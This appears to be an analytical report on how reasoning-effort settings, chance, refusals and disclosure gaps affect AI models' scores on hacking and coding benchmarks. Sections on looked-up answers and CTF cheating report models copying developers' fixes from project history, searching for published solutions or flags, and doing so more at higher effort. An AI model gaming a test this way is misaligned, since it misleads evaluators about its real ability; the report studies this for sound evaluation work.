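Scores were higher at the top effort level than at the bottom in eleven of the twelve rows that have figures for both, though in one of the eleven the difference was a single answer. In seven rows, the score rose by ten points or more. A gap of that size between two models on a leaderboard would look like a clear win for one of them.

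Scores at the levels in between are less orderly. Eight of the rows include a middle level, and only GLM-5.1 with feedback improved at every step. Opus 4.7 got worse at every step, three rows dipped in the middle, and three peaked there. Some of this is surely noise, since the dip for GLM-5.1 without feedback is a difference of two tasks. Still, an evaluator who has tested only low and high effort can't assume that the medium score falls between them.

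For agents that attack programs or look for flaws in them, the gains look more alike as a share of the tasks failed at the lowest effort level. Going from the lowest level to the highest recovered between 11% and 18% of those failures. GPT-5 on CyberGym failed 277 tasks at minimal effort, and its net gain at high was 43, or 16% of them. The share was 14% for Codex and 11% for GPT-5 on reverse engineering, and 18% and 13% for GLM-5.1 with and without feedback. This is a small set of noisy results, and Opus 4.7 is an exception, but it helps reconcile two seemingly opposite conclusions. Benkraouda and colleagues say that effort rescues few failures, and Shi and colleagues say that it materially affects performance, but their numbers are similar.

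The effect of more effort depends on the model. On the same reverse-engineering challenges and in the same harness, Opus 4.7 got worse with more effort while Codex and GPT-5 got better. The $3 limit may explain part of this, since it constrained Opus more than Codex, and Opus might have improved with effort under a higher limit. On the detection rules, GPT-5.1 gained six times as much from low to high effort as GPT-5 did, even though the two models come from the same company and their effort levels have the same names.

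The gain from more effort also depends on the task. In the table, GPT-5 gained 14 points on CyberGym, 7 on reverse engineering and 2 on detection rules. Some of the difference is because the CyberGym test started from minimal, a level below low. The step from medium to high, which two of the studies include, is a fairer comparison. It raised GPT-5's reverse engineering score by more than seven points, from a medium score below 36.4%, and lowered its detection rules score by one point.

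The defensive tasks in the table gained the least from effort above medium, and this may be a real difference between attack and defence. A hacking agent often makes no progress until it solves one difficult problem, and more thinking can help it do that. A defensive agent often has to find the right place to look, which more thinking may help with less. But four rows from two studies are limited evidence, and all four stop at high, while most of the gains in the other rows came at xhigh or the model's highest level. Settling this would take a run of the defensive tasks at xhigh or max, and nobody has published one.

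### Benchmarks and models without a test

No published test appears to vary only the effort level on Cybench, although it is one of the most widely quoted hacking benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* varied how much money a model could spend on each Cybench challenge but kept the effort level the same. The GPT-5.6 charts appear to be the only effort curves for CVE-Bench, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

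*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's runs on two of these benchmarks in detail but does not name an effort level. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws. On ExploitGym, it built a working exploit for 157 of 898 flaws within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ExploitBench harness allowed 300 turns, and one of its two versions urged a model that stopped early to use its remaining turns. Higher effort also makes a model keep going, so effort might matter less in that version, and anyone testing effort would have to report which version they used.

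We found no tests of OpenAI's o-series or Gemini models at different effort levels on a security benchmark. These studies report one score for each o-series model, such as 47.1% for o3 and 36.0% for o4-mini on the detection rules. The closest result for Gemini comes from CLASHarness, which is not a hacking test. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score there fell sharply above low effort. If Gemini models behave the same way in a hacking harness that allows few steps, they could score much lower at medium or high effort than at low.

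## Chance, ceilings, refusals and looked-up answers

GPT-5 solved more of CyberGym at high effort than at minimal, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer reverse-engineering challenges at extra-high effort than at low. Neither result proves that effort changed how well the model can hack. Gaps like these could also come from a few lucky runs, from the model refusing some tasks, or from it finding published answers instead of working them out. When two effort levels score the same, the benchmark may be too easy or too hard to separate them.

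### How large a gap chance can produce

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-5's 22.0% on 300 CyberGym tasks has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. GLM-5.1's 38.3% on 60 SWE-Test tasks has a margin of about 12 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The difference between two scores contains the error of both:

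1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here is what that formula gives for three of the effort comparisons:

| Model and test | Lower effort | Higher effort | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on CyberGym, minimal and high | 23 of 300 | 66 of 300 | +14.3 | +9 to +20 |
| GLM-5.1 on SWE-Test with feedback, low and high | 15 of 60 | 23 of 60 | +13.3 | −3 to +30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on reverse engineering, low and extra-high | 30 of 58 | 26 of 58 | −6.9 | −25 to +11 |

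The first two gains are almost the same size, but only the CyberGym gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. The SWE-Test interval includes zero, so the gain could be entirely luck. It also includes a gain of 30 points, so the result isn't evidence that effort doesn't matter. GLM-5.1 also improved in the version without feedback, from 4 tasks to 11. Pooling both versions gives 19 of 120 at low effort and 34 of 120 at high, with an interval for the gain of about 2 to 23 points. Pooling overstates the evidence somewhat, because both versions use the same 60 target branches, but a real effect is more likely than not.

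The counts for Opus 4.7 assume that Benkraouda and colleagues used 58 challenges. If they used 29, the interval would be even wider. The model's steady decline from low to high to extra-high effort is weaker evidence than it looks, because three scores would land in that order about one time in six even if effort made no difference.

If two runs each try Cybench's 40 challenges once and both score near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 22 percentage points. That is larger than any gain from higher reasoning effort in the security tests so far.

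### Comparing the same tasks

These intervals treat the two scores as if they came from separate random sets of tasks. In an effort comparison both scores usually come from the same set, so an evaluator can make a more precise comparison by counting the tasks that only one level solved and checking which level solved more of them. Tasks that both levels solved, or both failed, don't show which level is better. If effort made no difference, each task that only one level solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either level, which is the idea behind McNemar's test.

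Sun and colleagues used it to compare two versions of SWE-Bench Pro, the software repair benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh solved 34 of 44 tasks in the first version and 26 in the second. The formula above gives an inconclusive gap of 18 points, with an interval from about −1 to 37. But Sol solved eight tasks only in the first version and none only in the second. Eight coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

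The same test can show that a gap is weak evidence of a real difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it lost eight tasks and gained five. A coin tossed 13 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 5's drop from 90 to 85 solved tasks on DeepSWE came from 12 losses and 7 gains, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

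A paired test needs a record of which tasks each level solved. Shi and colleagues report totals for GLM-5.1, and the same totals fit very different records:

| Solved only at low effort | Solved only at high effort | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.13 |

All three rows are consistent with 15 solves at low effort and 23 at high effort. The first row would be strong evidence that effort helped, and the last would be weak evidence.

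Without task-level records, a reader can still estimate the effect of chance from how often outcomes typically change between runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, provides such a rate for CTF challenges. The team ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three different prompts. In pairs of runs where the model had not cheated, the outcome on a given challenge changed 18.9% of the time. If those changes are equally likely to go in either direction, the typical net difference between two runs is √(23 × 0.189), or about two challenges, and the 95% margin is about four. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise readers to ignore differences of four challenges or fewer, or up to 17 percentage points on this set.

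In the three effort comparisons, the same rate gives a margin of about 15 tasks on CyberGym, where GPT-5 gained 43, and between six and seven tasks on the other two tests, where GLM-5.1 gained eight and Opus 4.7 lost four. GLM-5.1's gain is therefore just outside the margin. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed between the runs, which may have caused some of the changes, and because outcomes change less often on tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

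Repeated attempts reduce the luck in each task's result, but three attempts at one challenge give less information than one attempt at each of three challenges. *Beyond Success Rate*, which had three attempts at each Cybench challenge, handled this with a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a random set of challenges from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two conditions each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which ran from 4 to 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash's ten-point gain from a higher spending cap. Both scores in that comparison came from the same runs, and a higher cap could only add solved tasks. Effort comparisons lack this advantage because a change of effort alters the run from the first request, so it can lose tasks as well as gain them.

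### Ceilings and floors

A flat effort curve can mean that extra thinking doesn't help, or that scores are already at or near the benchmark's maximum, as with Mythos Preview's perfect score on 35 Cybench challenges.

The ceiling effect limits gains well before scores reach 100%. In the earlier comparisons of hacking agents, the highest effort level recovered 11% to 18% of the tasks that the model had failed at the lowest. If the share is 15%, a model that starts at 40% would gain 9 points; one that starts at 83%, like Mythos Preview on CyberGym, would gain about 2.5; and one that starts at 96% would gain 0.6. On 35 challenges, 0.6 points is about a fifth of one challenge.

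The simple margin of error also fails when a model solves every challenge. It comes out as zero, which would mean that a model with 35 solves out of 35 is certain to solve the next challenge. The Wilson interval, which Sun and colleagues use for their agent benchmarks, avoids this problem. For 35 out of 35, it runs from about 90% to 100%.

Benkraouda and colleagues varied the prompt rather than effort, but their results show how a ceiling can hide differences between settings. Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of the 27 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for school students, under each of four prompts. Anyone who tested only on picoCTF would conclude that the prompt makes no difference to this model. On the harder NYU challenges, its solve rate ranged from 48.3% to 55.2%. Across the four models tested with every prompt, the average picoCTF scores differed by only 2.8 points, while GPT-5.4's score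 on the NYU challenges ranged from 27.1% to 45.8%.

Scores near the floor can also hide differences. In Terminus 2, the simpler harness, GLM-5.1 passed 1.7% of SWE-Test's tasks with or without feedback, while in Claude Code feedback raised its score from 1.7% to 23.3%. An effort test in Terminus 2 would probably have shown no change either.

A benchmark with a middling average can also contain many tasks that every model passes or every model fails. All seven models that Shi and colleagues ran in Claude Code with feedback passed the tasks from mBedTLS, an encryption library, and Vorbis, an audio format. None passed the tasks from Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, or Ada, a library that reads web addresses. Such tasks count toward the total of 60 but may not show any difference between effort levels.

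Partial credit helps with floors. Benkraouda and colleagues score how many of eight reverse-engineering stages a run reached, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. GPT-5.3 Codex had the lowest solve rate of their nine models, at 44.7%, but reached the largest share of stages, at 62.1%. A model that moved from three stages to six at higher effort would improve on this measure even though its solve rate stayed the same. Partial credit doesn't help with ceilings, because a solved challenge already gets full credit, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

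### Refusals

Companies train their models to decline some hacking requests and also run filters that block replies. Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it.

In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges. Sol refused 106 of the 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. The harness counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an apology or a policy statement but no command, or if it was a notice that the provider's filter had intervened. It ended each attempt at the first refusal it detected.

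A score of 9.4% is 11 solves out of 117, and 117 minus 106 is also 11. Sol therefore solved every attempt that it did not refuse. The same subtraction gives a very different picture of the other models:

| Model | Refused, of 117 attempts | Published score | Solved, of the attempts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 110 of 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 |
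| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none to count |

The published scores rank the cheapest GPT-5.6 model first and the strongest last. The last column is not a fair ranking either, because a model may refuse the challenges it would have found hardest, and Sol made only 11 attempts.

Around 20 July the team's account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, and the team reran the GPT-5.6 models. Sol scored 87.2% and Terra 85.5%, while Luna fell to 72.6%. *Beyond Success Rate* does not attribute the whole change to the check, since the date and possibly OpenAI's servers also differed. Still, Sol's score rose 78 points with the same model, benchmark and effort level, a much larger change than in any effort comparison on a security test.

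It is unclear whether anyone has measured how effort itself changes how often a model refuses. *Beyond Success Rate* can't show this, because every GPT-5.6 and Fable run used high effort. More thought could make refusals less common if it helps a model recognise a CTF challenge as a legitimate exercise, or more common if the model recognises that the commands it is about to write are an attack. Longer runs also give a filter more chances to block a request. If a filter blocked one request in 100, it would affect 14% of 15-request runs and 25% of 28-request runs, which are about the lengths of GPT-5.6 Sol's software repairs at low and xhigh effort. On Cybench, though, Sol averaged only 1.4 commands per attempt, so most of its refusals must have come almost immediately, and run length would have made little difference.

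An evaluator who compares effort levels without counting refusals could mistake a change in refusal rate for a change in skill. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not refuse in any of its 117 attempts, which makes it easier to test.

Some failed runs resemble refusals but aren't labelled as refusals. Under one of Kouremetis and colleagues' prompts, xAI's Grok 4.20 ended 18 of the 23 challenges within six messages and issued no commands in 13 of them. The team left that run out of its results. *Beyond Success Rate* counted refused attempts as failures. Either choice is defensible, but they would produce very different scores for the same behaviour.

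### Looked-up answers

Agents search more at higher effort and sometimes find the answer. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's full change history, which for some tasks contains the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

Sun and colleagues built a corrected version that removes the history and blocks most of the internet, leaving only approved sources of software packages. They kept the same 44 tasks and ran all eight models again. This table gives the change in solve rate, in percentage points, from each model's lowest reasoning level to the highest one tested:

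| Model | Levels | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | +16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | +16 | +11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | +45 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | +25 | −7 |
| Kimi K3 | low to max | +27 | +16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | +25 | +18 |
| Inkling | low to max | +48 | +30 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | +5 | −11 |

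The gain from effort shrank for every model, with the median falling from 25 points to about 10. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain disappeared. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the individual changes are noisy, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all eight models. Blocking the internet also blocks documentation that agents could use legitimately, which may account for some of the drop.

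In the corrected version, Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the network restrictions blocked the attempts. Its tendency to look up answers therefore rises with effort whether or not the lookups succeed.

Looking up an answer doesn't always change the result. On one task, Sol passed with reasoning switched off, repairing the fault from the description and the code in 15 requests for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then searched the history, found the developers' repair, copied it over its own and confirmed that the two files matched. That run also passed, but it took 27 requests and cost $1.00. Here the lookup seems to have been an extreme form of the checking that agents do more of at high effort.

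### Cheating on hacking challenges

CTF challenges are vulnerable to the same problem because players publish write-ups of their solutions after a competition. Many of the answers to Cybench's challenges are therefore online.

Kouremetis and colleagues gave their 22 models web search along with the usual tools and then audited every run. A language model read the transcripts, a program scanned them for suspicious searches and commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team counted a run as cheating if the model searched for the challenge's solution or looked for the flag in its own machine's files instead of attacking the target. Models were allowed to read about general techniques.

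When the models were given no instruction about cheating, 78 of the 210 successful attempts (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The models passed 41.5% of challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, two of them without cheating.

Discarding the cheated passes, however, understates the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no instruction, but only eight of them cleanly. When the prompt told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. It could evidently solve most of these challenges and had taken shortcuts because they were available. The raw score of 19 was therefore a much better estimate of its ability than the clean score of eight.

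Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST's AI centre reported it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition and partly to the lack of any warning in their baseline. Their 37.1% figure shouldn't be applied to evaluations without internet access, since 96% of the baseline cheating involved web search. Models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of challenges when given no instruction against it, 18.6% when politely told not to, and 8.5% when threatened with automatic failure.

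Britain's AISI found the same tendency in its own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

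The link between effort and looking up answers has been measured on coding tasks, but no published study appears to have measured it on CTFs. Kouremetis and colleagues varied the prompt, not the effort level. The coding result probably carries over to CTFs when agents have web access, because in both settings models at higher effort take more steps and look for more information. In the Dreadnode runs, the median cheating attempt began 42% of the way through the session, so an agent that gives up early at low effort may stop before it tries to search.

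Models can also recall answers from memory, without internet access. When Benkraouda and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 only the descriptions of the picoCTF challenges, with no files or tools, it produced the exact flag for two of the 27 (7.4%). No model produced an exact flag for an NYU challenge. The team also renamed the NYU challenges that each model had solved and ran them again. GPT-5 solved 70% of its set the second time. Some of that drop is probably chance, since some of the original successes were lucky, and the team had no second run with the original names for comparison. Nobody has tested whether more thinking helps a model recall a flag.

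This affects some security results more than others, depending on the test. SWE-Test's agents had internet access, but the inputs they had to find came from the team's own automated testing, and there was no public solution. GLM-5.1's gain there is therefore more likely to reflect better reasoning than a similar gain on Cybench with web search would be.

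## What published cyber results say about the setting

Readers can check whether effort explains a gap between two hacking scores only if both publishers say which level they used. OpenAI has run similar hacking tests since 2024 and describes them at length, so its system cards show how this reporting developed. Across seven cards from December 2024 to August 2026, OpenAI did not give the effort level for its own hacking tests until July 2026, though it gave the level for some coding and research tests before then.

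### OpenAI's cards up to March 2026

When OpenAI published the o1 system card in December 2024, developers could not yet choose an effort level, so there was no public setting to report. OpenAI said it aimed to test the "worst known case" and listed extra training, better tools around the model and prompting as ways to do so, but not letting the model think for longer. The CTF scores came from the version of o1 with safety training, which may have scored lower than a version without it.

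Developers had a reasoning effort setting by April 2025, and OpenAI reported it in parts of the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The card's scores on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, represent "high reasoning effort and one attempt per problem". OpenAI used the same level on PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce published AI research. In a table of multilingual multiple-choice scores, it included the level in the models' names, such as "o3-high" and "o4-mini-high".

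That card doesn't label its hacking results with a reasoning effort setting. o3 solved 59% of the professional CTFs, compared with 13% for o1 four months earlier, and OpenAI attributes the gain to better use of tools and long runs. More reasoning effort could also have helped, but readers can't tell. OpenAI was more careful about web browsing, plotting only results without it because a model that can browse can look up the answers.

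OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) again lists high effort for SWE-Lancer and PaperBench but not for the CTFs. It gives one setting, verbosity, for all of its tests of dangerous capabilities. Verbosity controls the length of the model's visible replies. OpenAI used the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, which was above the "high" setting available to developers, so an outside team couldn't have reproduced the set-up at any effort level. OpenAI warns that changes in verbosity can change scores but gives no similar warning about effort.

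One hacking result in the GPT-5 system card is hard to interpret without the effort level. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, the smaller GPT-5 Thinking Mini solved one scenario in 2 of 30 attempts without help, and with hints it was the first model to break into a simulated online shop. GPT-5 Thinking solved nothing without hints. OpenAI thinks the smaller model likely did better because GPT-5 Thinking typically produced shorter runs, but it doesn't report run lengths or the effort level. A higher level might have lengthened the larger model's runs and closed the gap, or that model may already have been at its highest level and stopped early anyway.

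OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) has the clearest case of two testers disagreeing about whether a new model improved on GPT-5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight cyber range scenarios, while GPT-5 had failed all four it tried. But the testing company Irregular found the new model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The new model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and 1.

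OpenAI's explanation is that Irregular had too little time to make full use of compaction, whereas OpenAI allowed up to 10 context windows in its own hacking tests. This explanation is plausible, since long runs raise cyber scores in other tests too. But OpenAI's card gives no effort level for either set of results, so a difference in effort could also have contributed. The omission is odd because the same card says OpenAI ran PaperBench at "Extra High reasoning effort". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the company's risk findings, recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers bring out a model's full ability.

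Irregular's next published results did state the effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular tested the model "with xhigh reasoning effort", up to 1,000 turns per challenge and compaction every 100,000 tokens. The disclosure may have been a response to the advisory group. The card still gives no effort level for OpenAI's own hacking tests, although it gives one, medium, for a chart of how well a monitor can detect misconduct from GPT-5.4's reasoning.

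OpenAI probably ran its hacking tests at high effort or above throughout this period. The CTFs were part of the same risk assessment as SWE-Lancer and PaperBench, and that assessment aimed to find the most a model could do. The verbosity note also suggests that one configuration covered the whole assessment. But OpenAI named the effort level for only two of the tests, which would be strange if they all ran at the same level. GPT-5 gained 14 points on CyberGym between minimal and high effort, so guessing the wrong level could considerably change a reader's view of a model.

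### What twelve sets of tests disclose

The table below covers OpenAI's own hacking tests in the seven cards and five sets of tests by outside evaluators that OpenAI summarises there. Pattern Labs is Irregular's former name.

| Model and date of card | Tester | Effort level | Attempts | Run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | Not stated (no public setting yet) | 12 per CTF | "up to 60 rounds of tool use" |
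| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | 16 per CTF, 16 or 30 per cyber range | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | 16 per CTF, 30 per cyber range | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Pattern Labs | Not stated | "multiple times" | 50 turns |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | 16 per CTF, 16 per cyber range | "up to 10 context windows" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
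| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated | 16 per CTF, 3 on CVE-Bench, 16 per cyber range | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Irregular | "with xhigh reasoning effort" | Not stated | 1,000 turns |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | OpenAI | "a curve across different levels of effort" | 3 on CVE-Bench, 5 on ExploitBench, not stated for CTFs | 2 and 6 hours on ExploitGym, otherwise not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
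| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 10 per cyber range, not stated for CTFs | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | OpenAI | "maximum reasoning effort" | 3 on CVE-Bench, 16 per cyber range, not stated for CTFs | Not stated |

Three of the twelve rows list the reasoning effort, and all three date from March 2026 or later. Eight give the number of attempts for at least some of the tests, and five give some kind of run limit. No row lists a thinking budget, because OpenAI's models take effort levels instead, and none describes a hacking test with reasoning switched off. The July 2026 card comes closest to reporting how much the model actually reasoned, since OpenAI plots scores on two benchmarks against output tokens.

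These counts describe this sample only. The table leaves out, for example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Pattern Labs' tests of o3 and o4-mini. All twelve sets of results appear in documents that one company wrote, and the outside evaluators may have given fuller details elsewhere.

Even where the number of attempts is clear, the scoring can be ambiguous. In the four cards from o3 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt. Suppose a model solves a challenge in k of its 16 attempts. The chance that a random 12 of them include at least one success is

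1 − C(16 − k, 12) / C(16, 12)

where C(n, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 attempts from n. One success in 16 gives 75%, and two give 95%. But "the best set" could mean that OpenAI picked the 12 most favourable attempts. In that case a single success would count as a full solve, and the score for such a challenge would be a third higher. The ambiguity matters most for challenges at the edge of a model's ability, where extra effort may turn a challenge that it never solves into one that it solves once or twice.

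In July 2026, OpenAI began to show effort levels for its CTFs and stopped describing the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% is presumably an average over several attempts, because no whole number of solves out of 63 challenges gives that score (61 would be 96.8%).

### OpenAI's rule for choosing effort

The July card was the first of the seven to treat effort as part of a hacking result. It also reports that OpenAI ran ExploitBench with "reasoning continuity", a detail few evaluators mention. This presumably means that the harness returned the model's earlier reasoning to it on later turns. Without that, a model at high effort could work out a plan before one command and lose it by the next. Two evaluators who both used high effort could get different scores if only one kept the reasoning.

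OpenAI described other tests in the card less exactly. It picked its 63 CTFs with the help of "high compute" runs and ruled out the Critical risk level with "high test-time-compute" set-ups. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. More of it could mean a higher effort level, longer runs or many attempts in parallel. In VulnLMP, one of the tests OpenAI used to rule out the Critical level, the harness could follow many lines of investigation in parallel, and some campaigns lasted several days. OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they matter more than a benchmark score, but nobody outside the company could repeat them from the description.

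On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and gave paying users a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response. In the accompanying card, OpenAI said that as a general rule it runs capability tests at the model's "maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound of capabilities". It runs safety tests, such as checks for disallowed content, at the "lowest reasoning deployment settings", because most people use the model that way.

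The rule fits the purpose of each kind of test. A test of dangerous skills should find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, including by raising the effort level, while a test of everyday behaviour should resemble everyday use. Before August 2026, readers had to guess which of these purposes was the reason for the effort level used to get a given score.

Even at maximum effort, a result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Later in the same card, OpenAI says that its "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", since better prompts, more training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more. The o1 card, from 2024, has almost the same list. Maximum effort removes one reason for underestimating a model, but the others remain, including the run limits, which the August card doesn't give.

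The highest effort level is also not always the best, as Claude Opus 4.7's falling reverse-engineering scores suggest, and an evaluator who tests only the top level would miss a higher score at a lower level. A month later, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra instead reported each model's best score at any level. This method catches such scores, but anyone repeating the result would have to run every level to find the right one.

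OpenAI's models can also be made to think more with pro mode, a setting separate from effort level that the August rule doesn't mention. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests when it released GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that runs extra reasoning in parallel, because it considered the results for standard GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies".

The August rule covers the new models but may not cover the older ones they are compared with. OpenAI compares the updated GPT-5.6 models with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 13 cyber range scenarios. For GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, the outcome of every scenario is the same as in the March card, so OpenAI probably copied the results instead of running the models again. Their overall pass rates fell from 80% to 76.9% and from 73.3% to 69.2%, only because OpenAI had removed two scenarios that both models had passed.

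If so, the table sets a model at maximum effort beside models whose effort level OpenAI never published. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 10 of its 12 scenarios, compared with 12 of 13 for GPT-5.5. It is surprising that the newer model did worse at maximum effort. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a single lucky run could account for much of the gap. The August tests also used "near-final" versions of the models rather than the released ones.

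How dangerous a model is at hacking depends on both what it can do and what it refuses to do. The phrase "all safety evaluations" seems to include tests of whether the model refuses harmful hacking requests. If so, OpenAI measures hacking skill at the highest reasoning effort and refusals at the lowest, and the refusal rates may not hold for an attacker who raises the effort.

### Irregular and AISI

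Irregular has tested OpenAI's models with three groups of challenges since GPT-5, and it is the only outside evaluator in the table to have stated an effort level. Its average success rates show how much the test conditions have changed along with the models:

| Model | Evasion | Vulnerability research | Network attacks | Effort | Turns allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51% | 35% | 49% | Not stated | 50 |
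| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 43% | 41% | 37% | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 73% | 88% | xhigh | 1,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 92% | 100% | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 91% | 98% | Not stated | Not stated |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the success rate on vulnerability research doubled and the rate on network attacks rose by 39 percentage points. In the same seven months, the turn limit rose from 50 to 1,000 and the set of challenges changed somewhat. Irregular and AISI have both found that newer models gain more from long runs, so some of the rise probably comes from the higher turn limit and perhaps from the higher reasoning effort. Readers can't tell how much, because nobody published GPT-5's effort level or GPT-5.4's score at 50 turns.

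Scores on evasion, which tests whether the model can get past detection and security controls, stayed between 43% and 56% for all five models. This is some evidence that more turns and more effort don't help much on evasion, unlike on the other two groups. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 52% is in the same range.

Irregular's results for the same model also differ between publications. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% on evasion in OpenAI's July card but 51% in Irregular's later report on GPT-6 Astra. That difference is larger than the one-point gap between Sol and Astra in the later report. Chance, a changed harness or a different effort level could each explain the five-point difference. The July card doesn't include the effort level, so effort can't be ruled out.

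On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, Sol averages 28% in one publication and 27% in the other. This difference is too small to matter when comparing Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular reports scored 59%. However, Astra solved only 20 of the 22 challenges in the three groups at least once, while Sol had solved all 22. A model can have a higher average and still miss a challenge that an older model occasionally solves.

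The July card reports AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give the effort level. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 95.0% of AISI's expert-level CTFs, compared with 85.0% for GPT-5.5, and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10. The card also gives none of the run limits that AISI asks other evaluators to publish. OpenAI wrote the summary, so AISI may not be responsible for the omission.

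### When the answer is "default"

Some publishers say they used the default effort, which is more informative than not reporting the effort at all. Anthropic reported that its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview ran with "no thinking, default effort". Readers can look up the default only if the developer has documented it. Defaults also change between models, so "default effort" could mean different levels in two model cards.

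In SWE-Test, Shi and colleagues said that GLM-5.1 ran at its default effort level in their main comparison but didn't name the level, so readers can't tell how much of its apparent gain from effort was chance.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI avoided this problem for verbosity, though not for effort. It wrote that the coding score in its launch post used the default verbosity and gave the value, "verbosity = medium". This one-line note will still make sense after the default changes. None of the seven cards has a similar line for a hacking test.

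Anthropic also reports effort levels inconsistently, and its account of Mythos Preview's exploit-writing gives none. Some outside sources do report them. Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Success Rate* both name effort settings, and Wizwand's public CyberGym listing shows the effort level and harness beside GPT-5's scores.

Developers can also get a setting wrong in their own tests. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, to correct "a misconfiguration". In the change log, OpenAI didn't name the setting or explain how it found the error. Outsiders could catch a similar mistake in a hacking score only by running the same test at the published settings, but the effort level isn't published for nine of the twelve sets of tests in the table.

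## Reproducing scores and ranking models when effort is unstated

The case against publishing a hacking score without its effort level has four steps:

1. A model's score depends on its effort level.
2. Published results often leave the level out.
3. Levels with the same name differ between companies, and sometimes between one company's models.
4. A gap between two published scores may therefore come from the settings and not from the models.

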